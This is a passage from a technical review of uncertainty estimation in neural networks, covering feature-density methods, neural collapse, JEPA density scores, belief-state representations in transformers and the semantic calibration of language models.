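With well-spaced features, an elaborate output layer may be unnecessary. That is the idea of Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, whose method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, using the usual log loss.
2. Pass the training images through it once more and, for each class y, compute the mean and covariance of the features. This gives one Gaussian per class, q(z|y).
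3. For a new image with features z, compute the density q(z) = Σ q(z|y)q(y), where q(y) is the share of training images in class y. A low density signals ignorance, and the classifier's prediction should not be trusted.
4. If the density is high, read the ambiguity from the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities (the softmax entropy).

The method needs both readings because the entropy of a single network's prediction is unreliable for unfamiliar images. Suppose five networks trained on handwritten digits see a picture of a shirt, and each assigns all its probability to a different digit. Their average prediction is spread over five digits, but each network's entropy is zero. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if the average predictions for two inputs have the same entropy, but the networks disagree more about one input, at least one network must have lower entropy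 on that input. Someone with a single network can't know whether it is the one that is confidently wrong.

Ordinary benchmarks hide this problem because they contain few ambiguous images. Dirty-MNIST addresses this by mixing normal handwritten digits with generated ones that could pass for two or more digits. Pictures of clothing served as the unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but clothing produced entropies over the whole range. Feature density separated digits from clothing, but clear and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities. As the training set grew, the density of digits rose while the entropy stayed about the same, which is expected if more data reduces a model's ignorance but does not make ambiguous images clearer.

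The separation also helped a classifier select which digits a human should label next, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting by low density brought the classifier to 70% accuracy with 240 labels. When it selected by high entropy, accuracy never got past about 50%, presumably because it kept selecting digits that no label could clear up.

On CIFAR-10, the method detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for an ordinary network's softmax entropy and 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks. That was an impressive result for a single network in 2021, but house numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. The method did less well on the paper's harder test, ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs from new classes that classifiers tend to label confidently. Its AUROC there was 0.59 with one residual network and 0.63 with another,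 which beat the alternatives, most of them near 0.5, but was still too low to be of much use.

Later work also casts doubt on how much the spectral normalization contributed. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) repeated the Dirty-MNIST test and found an AUROC of 0.99 for separating digits from clothing, both with and without spectral normalization. The classifier's entropy was worse at separating clear digits from ambiguous ones with spectral normalization (0.84) than without it (0.97). *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) attributes most of the reduction in collapse to the residual connections. Nearly all modern networks have these connections, which may be why an unconstrained ResNet does better than the theory of feature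 collapse would suggest.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Those tests mostly measure how well density identifies unfamiliar images. Self-evaluation requires judging whether an answer is wrong, and density did badly at this. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested networks on images that gradually moved away from the training data, such as photographs with increasing blur or noise and simulated street scenes as the sun set and rain fell. They describe the result as poor calibration, but they measured ranking, using the AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones. In the street scenes, the network labels every pixel, so each pixel counts as a prediction.

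| Score | Altered CIFAR-10 | Altered CIFAR-100 | Simulated streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| Feature density (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

In the street scenes, density ranked errors slightly worse than chance. This test is a little unfair to the method, because Mukhoti and colleagues meant density to be read together with entropy, and an ambiguous image can lead to a wrong answer even if it is familiar. But the gap is too large for that to be the only explanation, because the entropy of an unconstrained network did much better by itself. Postels and colleagues suggest that features also encode much about an image that is irrelevant to whether the prediction is right, so an unusual position in feature space is a poor sign of error. SNGP,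 which did better, derives its uncertainty from its predictions.

They also varied how strongly each method regularized its features. Stronger regularization did not consistently improve the ranking for the methods that preserve distances, as it should have if collapse were the main obstacle. They attribute this to the methods preserving distances between pixel values, which are a poor measure of whether two images show similar things.

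### The cost of keeping everything

Preserving distances can also interfere with the task. A classifier generalizes partly by ignoring what doesn't matter, such as the colour of a digit, and a network that has to keep colour may come to rely on it. When Charpentier and colleagues trained on plain digits and tested on coloured ones, the two-sided constraint reduced accuracy on the coloured digits. It improved detection of unfamiliar images on simple datasets, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on microscope images of tissue.

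Benkert, Prabhushankar and Al Regib (2024), in *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions*, give a theoretical version of the objection. If learning means keeping what predicts the label and compressing everything else, then preserving a distance helps only when that distance carries information about the label. In their experiments, SNGP performed worse in a deeper network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.0% at 50 layers to 90.5% at 152, while an ordinary ResNet's rose from 95.5% to 95.9%. SNGP's AUROC for detecting house numbers also fell, from 0.976 to 0.847, below the ordinary network's 0.928. Benkert et al. attribute the loss of accuracy to the bounds loosening as they multiply through more layers. A looser constraint could well explain the worse detection, but it is less clear why it would reduce accuracy.

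A gentler approach adds a reconstruction term, training the network so that a second network can rebuild the image from its features. Charpentier and colleagues found that even with this term, properties with no bearing on the label could still collapse completely. The term brought small gains on digits and none on CIFAR-100. A likely reason is that the reconstruction error, like the prediction error, is averaged over training images. It doesn't penalize the network for how it handles images it never sees, and it hardly penalizes losing a detail that affects few pixels.

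Better pretraining data helped more. For DUE on CIFAR-100, pretraining the network on ImageNet raised the score for detecting unfamiliar images from 80 to 90 out of 100, and accuracy from 72% to 82%. Pretraining on a tenth of CIFAR-100 lowered both. The breadth of the training data is therefore a choice that affects how much of the information needed for detection the features keep.

### Neural collapse

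Another choice is how long to train. Engineers often keep training a classifier long after it gets every training image right, and this leads to neural collapse. In this state, the features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the class centres are equally far from the overall centre and as far from one another as possible. The weights of the final layer line up with those centres, and the classifier picks the class whose centre is nearest to the image's features.

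It is tempting to treat this as the cause of feature collapse, but the two are different. Neural collapse concerns familiar images of one class, which end up close together. Feature collapse concerns unfamiliar images, which end up among the familiar ones. If all the dogs shrink to a point, there is more empty space around them, and a fox that lands in it is easier to spot. What neural collapse does remove is density within a class. A typical golden retriever and a very odd one get the same vector, even if the fox gets another. (This is the extreme case. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, note that the collapse often appears on the training images but not on new images of the same classes.)

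To see which effect is stronger, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, built networks designed to collapse in the projector but not in the encoder. The encoder, the main body of the network, had an extra loss that pushed each image's features away from those of its nearest neighbour in the batch. The projector, which followed the encoder, had two layers with frozen weights arranged in the symmetric pattern that neural collapse produces. They trained the networks on 100 ImageNet classes and ran two tests using eight other datasets. In the first, they counted how many unfamiliar images a detector accepted when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. In the second, they trained a small classifier on the frozen features to recognize each new dataset's classes and counted its errors.

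| Network and layer | Spread within classes | Unfamiliar images accepted | Errors on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

In all three networks, the more collapsed layer was better for detecting unfamiliar images and worse for recognizing what they showed. This doesn't fit well with the simple view that collapse destroys the signal and preventing collapse restores it. Both results are possible because a layer can contain information that a particular method can't use. The encoder, which was less collapsed, must hold more information about the unfamiliar images, since a classifier trained on it could tell their classes apart much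 better. But the detector had no unfamiliar images to learn from, so it needed them to stand out already, and they stood out more when the familiar images formed tight clusters.

The encoder and projector differ in more than collapse, but a closer comparison also links collapse in the projector to better detection. When the researchers let the projector's weights train normally, it collapsed less and the share of unfamiliar images accepted rose from 65.1% to 74.0%. Collapse is not the whole explanation, because their version of ViT-Tiny had a slightly less collapsed projector than the standard one and still detected unfamiliar images better. Accepting 65% of unfamiliar images is also poor detection, even though the standard VGG17 accepted 95%.

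How well a detector works also depends on how collapsed the features are. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many detectors across several kinds of network and found that scores based on class centres and decision boundaries did better when the features were more collapsed, while other kinds did better when they were less collapsed. They then fitted a simple model to one network design and used it to pick a shortlist of detectors for another, based on eight measurements of collapse on the training data. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice. A bad result from one detector is therefore weak evidence that the features lack the information.

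### Reading other layers and other directions

If the last layer has collapsed, the self-evaluation can use an earlier one. Jimenez and Katzfuss use two measurements to choose the layer. The first is the share of the total variance that lies within classes, and they count a layer as collapsed when this share is below 20%. The second is the accuracy of classifying images by the nearest class centre. They take the most accurate layer that has not collapsed, compress its output and fit the Gaussians to the compressed output, without retraining the network.

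On Dirty-MNIST this raised the AUROC of a VGG-16, which has no residual connections, from 0.93 to 1.00 for digits against clothing. A layer-by-layer comparison of ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 showed that spectral normalization postponed the collapse to the final layer. Without it the collapse came earlier, but some layers before the collapse were already about as accurate as the last one. The ordinary network had therefore produced suitable features in its earlier layers, and spectral normalization mainly moved them to the final layer, where people usually look.

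Benkert and colleagues attach small classifiers to many layers of the network, compute an uncertainty at each, and weight these uncertainties so that their total predicts whether the classifiers disagree. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, this detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.859 for the ordinary network and 0.900 for SNGP. On CIFAR-10, SNGP was better, with 0.976 against 0.946. The method also worked on a pretrained ImageNet classifier, though it raised the AUROC for detecting altered images only from 0.867 to 0.885. Early layers alone gave poor uncertainty estimates because they hold so much information that is irrelevant to the task.

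Even the last layer may keep a signal in directions that barely affect the usual distances. After neural collapse, nearly all variation lies in the few directions that separate the classes, so these dominate any ordinary distance. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) split the features into these main directions and the remainder, measure the distance to the nearest training images in each part, and divide each distance by its normal spread. Familiar images hardly vary in the remainder, so even a tiny deviation there produces a large scaled distance. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the share of handwritten digits that the detector misclassified as familiar fell from 31.3% to 2.3%.

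That figure overstates the method's benefit. A simple score computed from the same classifier's outputs accepted only 0.01% of the digits, so the original error came from the distance measure rather than the network. With an ImageNet classifier, the method reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted only from 57.1% to 54.6%, and on ImageNet-O the share rose from 64.9% to 74.5%.

### Networks that have seen only one kind of image

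The hardest case for the second view is a classifier trained on a single domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs, because representing what all its images have in common does not help it predict the labels. *Beyond the Class Subspace* also identifies weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most engineers use in training, as something that could make the classifier discard this information. In a linear classifier, any weight on a direction unrelated to the label increases the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best solution sets it to zero. Weight decay thus produces some of the compression that the theorems about label blindness had to assume. The paper lists other pressures that work the same way in deep networks, including the common practice of randomly changing the colours of training images, which trains a network to ignore style.

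The paper also proves that distance-based detectors fail if unfamiliar images stray as little from the class directions as familiar ones do. Peng and colleagues prove that their detector's errors vanish as the classes shrink, provided that unfamiliar images stay a fixed distance away. Both theorems can be true, but each assumes where unfamiliar images land, which is the main question. The measurements in *Beyond the Class Subspace* fall between these two assumptions. In 38 of 40 ordinary training runs, images from other domains had more of their features outside the class directions than familiar images had, but this signal was often too weak for standard detectors to use.

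The paper proposes teacher-guided training to strengthen that signal. The teacher is DINOv2, the network trained on many kinds of images without labels. For each training image, the method takes the teacher's features, removes the directions that separate the classes, and trains the new network to predict what is left, alongside its normal task. The teacher is not needed after training. Across eight datasets, with a ResNet-50 and a Mahalanobis detector set to catch 95% of images from other domains, the false alarm rate on familiar images fell from 25.6% to 13.9%. For new classes within the same domain, the rate fell from 70.1% to 59.1%, and the paper still regards this problem as largely unsolved.

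This is the clearest evidence for the second view, because the architecture, the labelled images and the detector stayed the same, and accuracy hardly changed on most datasets. Two networks can be equally accurate yet differ widely in how well their features reveal an unfamiliar domain, so the loss is not inevitable in accurate predictors. But not every change in training helps. Supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, gave 32.0% false alarms on other domains, worse than ordinary training.

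All of these experiments are consistent with a weaker structural claim, that training a network to predict the target does not by itself encourage it to keep density information. The distance constraint, the teacher and the pretraining each add something that the labels do not supply. Reading an earlier layer needs no such addition, but it works only if that layer has not compressed the input too much, and the loss does not guarantee that such a layer exists.

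Each addition also relies on somebody's judgement, or on luck, to preserve the differences that will matter. The distance constraint preserves differences between pixels, and the teacher preserves those it learned to represent from its own training images. The earlier comparison with a fine-tuned ResNet showed that DINOv2 itself detects a change of domain far better than a new class within one.

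## The case that good prediction requires keeping the information

On the third view, a network with a demanding enough task keeps this information without a teacher or a distance constraint, because it needs the information to do the task well. The sufficiency argument behind the first view also supports this conclusion. A network can merge two inputs without increasing its loss only if they require the same prediction. Many inputs do when the target is one of ten labels, but hardly any do when the target is everything that comes next in a document. The log loss also penalizes misplaced confidence.

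### Encoders that spread out their outputs

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a network trained to predict the representation of one view of an input, such as a crop of a photograph, from another view. If prediction were the only training goal, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by mapping every photograph to the same vector. Engineers prevent this by adding a loss term that rewards the encoder for spreading out its outputs. *Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) argues that an encoder can't satisfy this term without learning the density of its training data.

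A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose the inputs are numbers, with 90% spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 10% spread evenly between 1 and 2. The encoder has to turn them into numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it keeps them in order, the inputs below 1 must fill the outputs from 0 to 0.9, and the inputs above 1 must fill the outputs from 0.9 to 1. The encoder therefore multiplies distances by 0.9 where inputs are common and by 0.1 where they are rare, and these factors equal the input densities.

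An image encoder f has thousands of inputs and outputs, and its stretching at x comes from the Jacobian J_f(x), the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ to σ_r, are the factors by which f stretches small distances in perpendicular directions, and their product is the factor for volume. If f merges no inputs, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of the outputs:

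p_Z(f(x)) = p(x) / (σ₁σ₂⋯σ_r)

JEPAs push their outputs towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. In many dimensions, nearly all points of such a distribution lie at about the same distance from the centre. (With 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance has a standard deviation of only 4.5% of its average.) The outputs therefore cover a sphere almost evenly, p_Z is almost constant, and p(x) has to be proportional to the product of the singular values. The logarithm of that product is what Balestriero and colleagues call JEPA-SCORE:

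JEPA-SCORE(x) = log σ₁ + log σ₂ + ⋯ + log σ_r

They first tested the score on artificial data with a known density. Its correlation with log p(x) ranged from 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the number of dimensions and samples, and mostly rose with more samples. They then computed it for three kinds of large pretrained model: DINOv2, I-JEPA (which predicts the features of hidden parts of an image) and MetaCLIP (which learns to match images with captions). The images scored as most and least probable within an ImageNet class were largely the same across models. Flying birds scored high and sitting birds scored low. Photographs of galaxies, which were not in the pretraining data, scored much lower than ImageNet photographs.

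The results on large models are only qualitative. The true density of images of flying birds is unknown, so the scores can't be checked against it, and the paper reports no AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images or wrong answers. The theorem also assumes Gaussian outputs, which I-JEPA and DINOv2 encourage only indirectly. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) enforces them directly by projecting the outputs onto many directions and penalizing departures from a bell curve. This should bring an encoder closer to the theorem's assumption, but the method was designed to produce better features for other tasks, and good performance on those tasks doesn't test the claim about density.

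It is also unclear whether the score measures how common an image was in training. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that I-JEPA gave higher scores to CIFAR-10 images that compress well as JPEG files, with a rank correlation of 0.58, so plain images tended to score higher than cluttered ones. That correlation alone is weak evidence, because plain images might also be more common. But Lu and colleagues also trained iGPT, a network that predicts images pixel by pixel, on a single cluttered photograph. This network can't have learned from that photograph that plain images are common, yet its densities ranked the test images in almost the same order as those of a network trained on the whole dataset, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.94 at two stages of training.

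A second image generator behaved much like iGPT, but a third did not (its correlation was 0.13). None of the three was a JEPA, so JEPAs may differ. One of the earlier results points the other way, because models pretrained on larger datasets gave lower scores to handwritten digits, which are very plain images.

### What merging does to the score

The theorem determines density only up to rescaling within each set of inputs that the encoder merges, and this exception matters for feature collapse. Suppose the encoder in the one-dimensional example folds the line at 1, so that 0.7 and 1.3 both become 0.7. Every output receives a density of 0.9 from one side of the fold and 0.1 from the other, which adds to 1 everywhere. The outputs are evenly distributed, but the encoder stretches nothing, and common and rare inputs get the same score.

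Balestriero and colleagues assume that the encoder gives the same features only to altered copies of the same photograph. Averaging over the copies then gives the density of the original. But an encoder with fewer outputs than pixels must also give the same features to some other images. If it gives an image of a fox the same features as an image of a dog, the fox's score may not reflect how rare foxes are.

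Under stronger assumptions, an optimal encoder can't merge images with different causes. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) study when this kind of training recovers the variables that produced the images, such as the joint angles of a robot arm. They assume that different values of the variables always produce different images. They prove that if the variables cover a sphere evenly and the encoder's outputs must cover the same sphere evenly, every optimal encoder recovers the variables up to a rotation or reflection. In their experiments, however, requiring the outputs to fit the wrong shape led the encoder to distort the variables, and nobody knows the right shape for ordinary photographs.

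Even an accurate JEPA-SCORE describes how the encoder responds to small changes in the input, and it isn't part of z. Training spreads the vectors evenly, so a method that looks for sparse regions among the features, as Deep Deterministic Uncertainty does, should find none in a perfectly trained JEPA. In the one-dimensional example, an output of 0.95 comes from a rare input. A probe trained on inputs labelled common or rare could learn this, but it can't be inferred from the distribution of the outputs alone.

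Computing the score requires the input and the encoder as well as z, and it is computationally demanding. *LeCellModel* (2026), which applies the score to gene activity in single cells, puts the computation for a transformer with over 100 million parameters at roughly 2,000 times that for its own small network. It also treats the score as a relative density and compares only cells of the same type, because gene data depart from the theorem's assumptions. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) describes the exact computation as impractical for image generation, which would have to repeat it at many steps.

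A JEPA's prediction error would be an easier way to detect unfamiliar input, but it can mislead. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) trained a predictor on the frozen representations of V-JEPA 2, a JEPA for video, and used its errors to pick out unusual driving clips. On a test that mixed several driving datasets, the errors scored an average precision of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On a fairer test, with all the clips from one dataset, they scored only 0.29, while a random ranking would score about 0.24. The high score on the mixed test came mostly from detecting which dataset a clip belonged to. A classifier trained with labels on the same representations reached 0.50, so the representations held information that the prediction error did not capture.

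In the JEPA theorem, density comes from the term that spreads the outputs, not from the prediction term. A defender of the second view could therefore fairly count the spreading term as one more addition, like the distance constraint.

In *Self-Supervised Learning Encodes Uncertainty*, Varona, Singh and Buckley (2025) show that when each view is too noisy to reveal exactly what the views have in common, a representation learned by self-supervised prediction carries the same information as a posterior. The posterior gives the probability of each possible cause, given what the network has seen. In a toy model where they could compute the posterior, the representations stayed correlated with it as they added noise, particularly with its variance. A correlation in a toy model is modest evidence, but experiments with sequences test the same idea much more closely.

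### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between states that an observer can't see and emits a symbol at each step. One of the examples in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) goes round a cycle of three states. It emits a 0 in the first, a 1 in the second, and a 0 or a 1 at random in the third. Someone who knows these rules but sees only the symbols has to work out where in the cycle the process is. Their belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state, and every new symbol x changes it by Bayes' rule:

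η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the old belief, T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new belief add up to 1. Starting from no information, the rule gives these beliefs about what the process will do next:

| Symbols so far | Emit the fixed 0 | Emit the fixed 1 | Emit at random | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
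|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After 01 and after 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, but for different reasons. After 01, the observer knows which state the process is in, and the next symbol is random. After 10, the next symbol is already determined, but the observer doesn't know which of two states the process is in. A network that represented these two histories identically could still predict the next symbol equally well. But if that symbol were a 0, the network would predict the following one less well, because that one is certain to be a 0 after 010 and a 1 after 100. To predict well at every position, a network has to represent some histories differently even though they call for the same prediction now.

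To see whether transformers do this, Shai and colleagues trained small ones on sequences from hidden Markov models. They recorded the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, for every possible input sequence, and fitted a linear map from it to the correct beliefs. For one process with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the linear map recovered that fractal from the last layer. The fractal emerged gradually over training. The map still recovered it when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

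The researchers used a second process to test whether the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next symbol. This process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about the process's state, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The distances between the beliefs recovered from the network closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched the differences in next-symbol probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The researchers could recover these beliefs only by using all the layers together. The last layer needs only the information that determines the next symbol, so a self-evaluation that reads the last hidden state could miss some of what the network has computed.

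The follow-up *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer computes its beliefs. Bayes' rule updates beliefs one symbol at a time, but the transformer's attention processes all earlier symbols at once. It adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with a weight that shrinks by a constant factor for every step back (0.55 in one of the processes studied). The sum only approximates the correct belief because it ignores interactions between symbols. The rest of the layer then adjusts it towards the correct belief.

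For some processes, the corrections have to alternate in sign, which a single attention head can't do because its weights are never negative. Networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, and adding a second head fixed the representation. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone could give that good prediction is linked to representing the beliefs well.

Still, good prediction doesn't require beliefs that a linear probe can read. According to a theorem cited by Shai and colleagues, a recurrent network, which carries only its state from one step to the next, must keep everything about the past that bears on the future to predict as well as possible. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a transformer, which can look back at earlier symbols. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the two-random-bits task perfectly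 without representing the beliefs linearly. The evidence that ordinary training produces linear beliefs comes from experiments.

The processes in these experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Natural language has far more hidden structure, and a model with limited capacity would have to compress its beliefs. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used more realistic text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea shifted its activations at every token along one of eight directions, each of which left a faint trace in the text. The directions formed a ring. At each token, there was a 95% chance of keeping the current direction and a 5% chance of moving to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the documents alone.

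A linear map from the new model's activations explained about half the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.49). The map picked the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer, which had access to the model that wrote the text. But another transformer, trained on text in which the directions changed in no particular order, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the result therefore comes from recognizing the current direction by its traces in the text, and only the difference of 0.08 suggests that the model had learned how the directions follow one another. As expected, this advantage was absent in the part of each document before the first change of direction.

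A belief state mostly concerns ambiguity that remains even for an observer who knows the process perfectly. This ambiguity is separate from what the model has failed to learn. An observer with the wrong rules also has a belief at every step, and that belief can be confident but wrong.

### Beliefs or copies of the input

The input determines the posterior, so a powerful enough probe can compute the posterior from any layer that retains the input, even if the network has computed none of it. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use the term "readout fallacy" for the mistake of crediting the network with the probe's computation. They criticize *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (2016), which had reported that small networks trained only to give a best estimate also represent how uncertain that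 estimate is. One piece of evidence was that a trained hidden layer could be reused, unchanged, in a larger network for another task, but a layer that copied its inputs would pass that test too.

A related conference paper, *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), sets three criteria for a probabilistic representation. It should generalize, giving the right posterior in conditions absent from training. It should be invariant, dropping input details that don't affect the posterior. And a simple decoder should be able to extract the posterior from it.

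The networks failed all three. In one task, the network had to estimate a stimulus from the responses of two groups of 50 noisy units. The strength of each group's response indicated how reliable that response was. Probes could recover the posterior from the network's hidden layer, but they could also reconstruct the inputs about as well as from a plain copy. When Kalburge and Lengyel trained the network at two low levels of reliability and tested it at higher ones, the posterior that the probe recovered was no better than one with the right centre and a fixed width. The network still estimated the stimulus well, but the probe could no longer recover how uncertain that estimate was.

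Recurrent networks did worse. They learned to track a changing quantity accurately from noisy measurements, but the posterior was harder to recover from them than from a simple store of recent measurements, and it became harder to recover as training went on. Cutting the hidden layer from 13 units to 5 didn't help, even though a layer that small should have forced the network to summarize.

Not all of this counts against self-evaluation, because a function h that estimates reliability can still work when z contains irrelevant details. It doesn't need z to be invariant. Kalburge and Lengyel recognize a weaker kind of representation, in which a linear readout can extract the posterior while other information is elsewhere in the vector. The transformers in the belief-state experiments seem to meet that standard. The beliefs became easier to recover during training, so the networks had done more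 than copy their input.

The training loss also differed. Kalburge and Lengyel's networks minimized squared error, which scores only a single estimate, so training didn't directly reward them for getting the width of the posterior right. A language model minimizes log loss, which scores the whole predicted distribution and is worse when that distribution is too narrow or too wide. Kalburge and Lengyel's results therefore show that a network can make accurate estimates without representing uncertainty well, but not that it can predict accurate probabilities without doing so.

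A more worrying limitation is that Shai and colleagues tested their probes only on new sequences from the same process. They did not test whether the beliefs stay correct when the process changes, which is when a model most needs accurate uncertainty estimates.

### The probability of a text

An image classifier never has to compute how probable its input is. A language model does so as a by-product of its ordinary work, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

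log p(x₁, …, x_T) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + ⋯ + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A program can compute a text's log density under a model by recording the probability the model gives each token and adding up the logarithms. Training adjusts the model to make this sum as high as possible on real text, so in this sense good next-token prediction and good density estimation are the same thing.

The model computes density one token at a time, but the loss doesn't require the last hidden state, or any other single state, to store this total. In the cycle of three states, the denominator in Bayes' rule is the probability of the new symbol given the earlier ones. For the sequence 01, the two denominators are 1/2 and 2/3, so its probability is 1/3. The sequence 01001 has probability 1/6. After either sequence, the observer is certain that the next symbol will be random, and so holds the same belief.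 The symbols that follow don't depend on how probable the past was, so a perfect predictor can discard that probability. The sufficiency argument therefore applies even here.

The last hidden state can, however, hold information about how normal a text is that the text's probability does not reveal. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a linear probe on the state at a sentence's last token to tell ordinary sentences from scrambled ones. The probe then predicted grammaticality better than the sentence's probability did, but it was worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. Its scores correlated only weakly with probability.

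### Calibrated answers from ordinary training

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that, under certain conditions, next-token training also gives a model a usable estimate of whether it will answer a question correctly, which the probability of the question doesn't provide. They measure this estimate by asking the model the same question 50 times and grouping the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that among questions where its confidence is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

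It isn't obvious why a model would have this property, because its training scores tokens and not meanings. The explanation has three steps:

1. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives 70% of its probability to its favourite answer, which is right only 60% of the time. Considering just whether the favourite is right, its average log loss is 1.00 bits. Shifting some probability away from every wording of the favourite, until 60% is left, would lower the loss to 0.97. A calibrated model can't gain anything from such a shift. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the reverse is also true: if no shift that depends only on the model's confidence would lower the loss, the model is calibrated.
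2. Training on next-token prediction should find any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. This is an assumption, with partial theoretical support.
3. The shift is easy to learn only if the model can tell in advance how its answers will be distributed. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token on, before it has settled on a wording. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the shift if the network had this information at every point in the answer.

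The model needs information about how concentrated its answers will be, but it doesn't need the right answer. Training on real text brings that concentration into line with how often the model is right. If this explanation is correct, a well-trained model must have information about how consistent its answers will be by the time it has read the question.

The theory predicts that base models, which have had only next-token training, will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or when a model uses chain of thought. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that people prefer or a checking program accepts, an objective with no special connection to calibration. With chain of thought, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on a hard problem it can't predict what answer that reasoning will reach.

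The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. Size made no clear difference to calibration, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. More accurate models weren't better calibrated either, which fits the theory, because a weak model can still predict its own answers.

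Many of the models with further training were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Three versions of one Mistral model give the cleanest comparison. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, which also uses log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A version then trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers was much worse. (Further training can also aim at calibration, for instance by rewarding agreement between samples that tracks correctness, as *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes.)

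Chain of thought also worsened calibration on the mathematics problems, but base models erred in the opposite direction, toward underconfidence. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, yet it made up a much smaller share of the 50 answers than its accuracy warranted. The same models were calibrated on the same kinds of problem when they had to answer immediately. This rules out the subject matter as the cause and supports the idea that calibration depends on whether the model can foresee its answer.

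Nakkiran and colleagues also tested that idea directly. They added a small number of trainable weights to base models of various sizes and trained them to predict, from a school mathematics problem alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. Models that learned to predict this more accurately were also better calibrated. This is evidence that the information is easy to extract from the network once it has processed the question. It doesn't quite show that the information is already available in the hidden state, because the added weights change the network's computation. A probe trained on frozen hidden states would be a stricter test.

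A model can be calibrated even if it is equally confident about every question. The theory explains why a model's confidence matches its accuracy on average, but not how reliably the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

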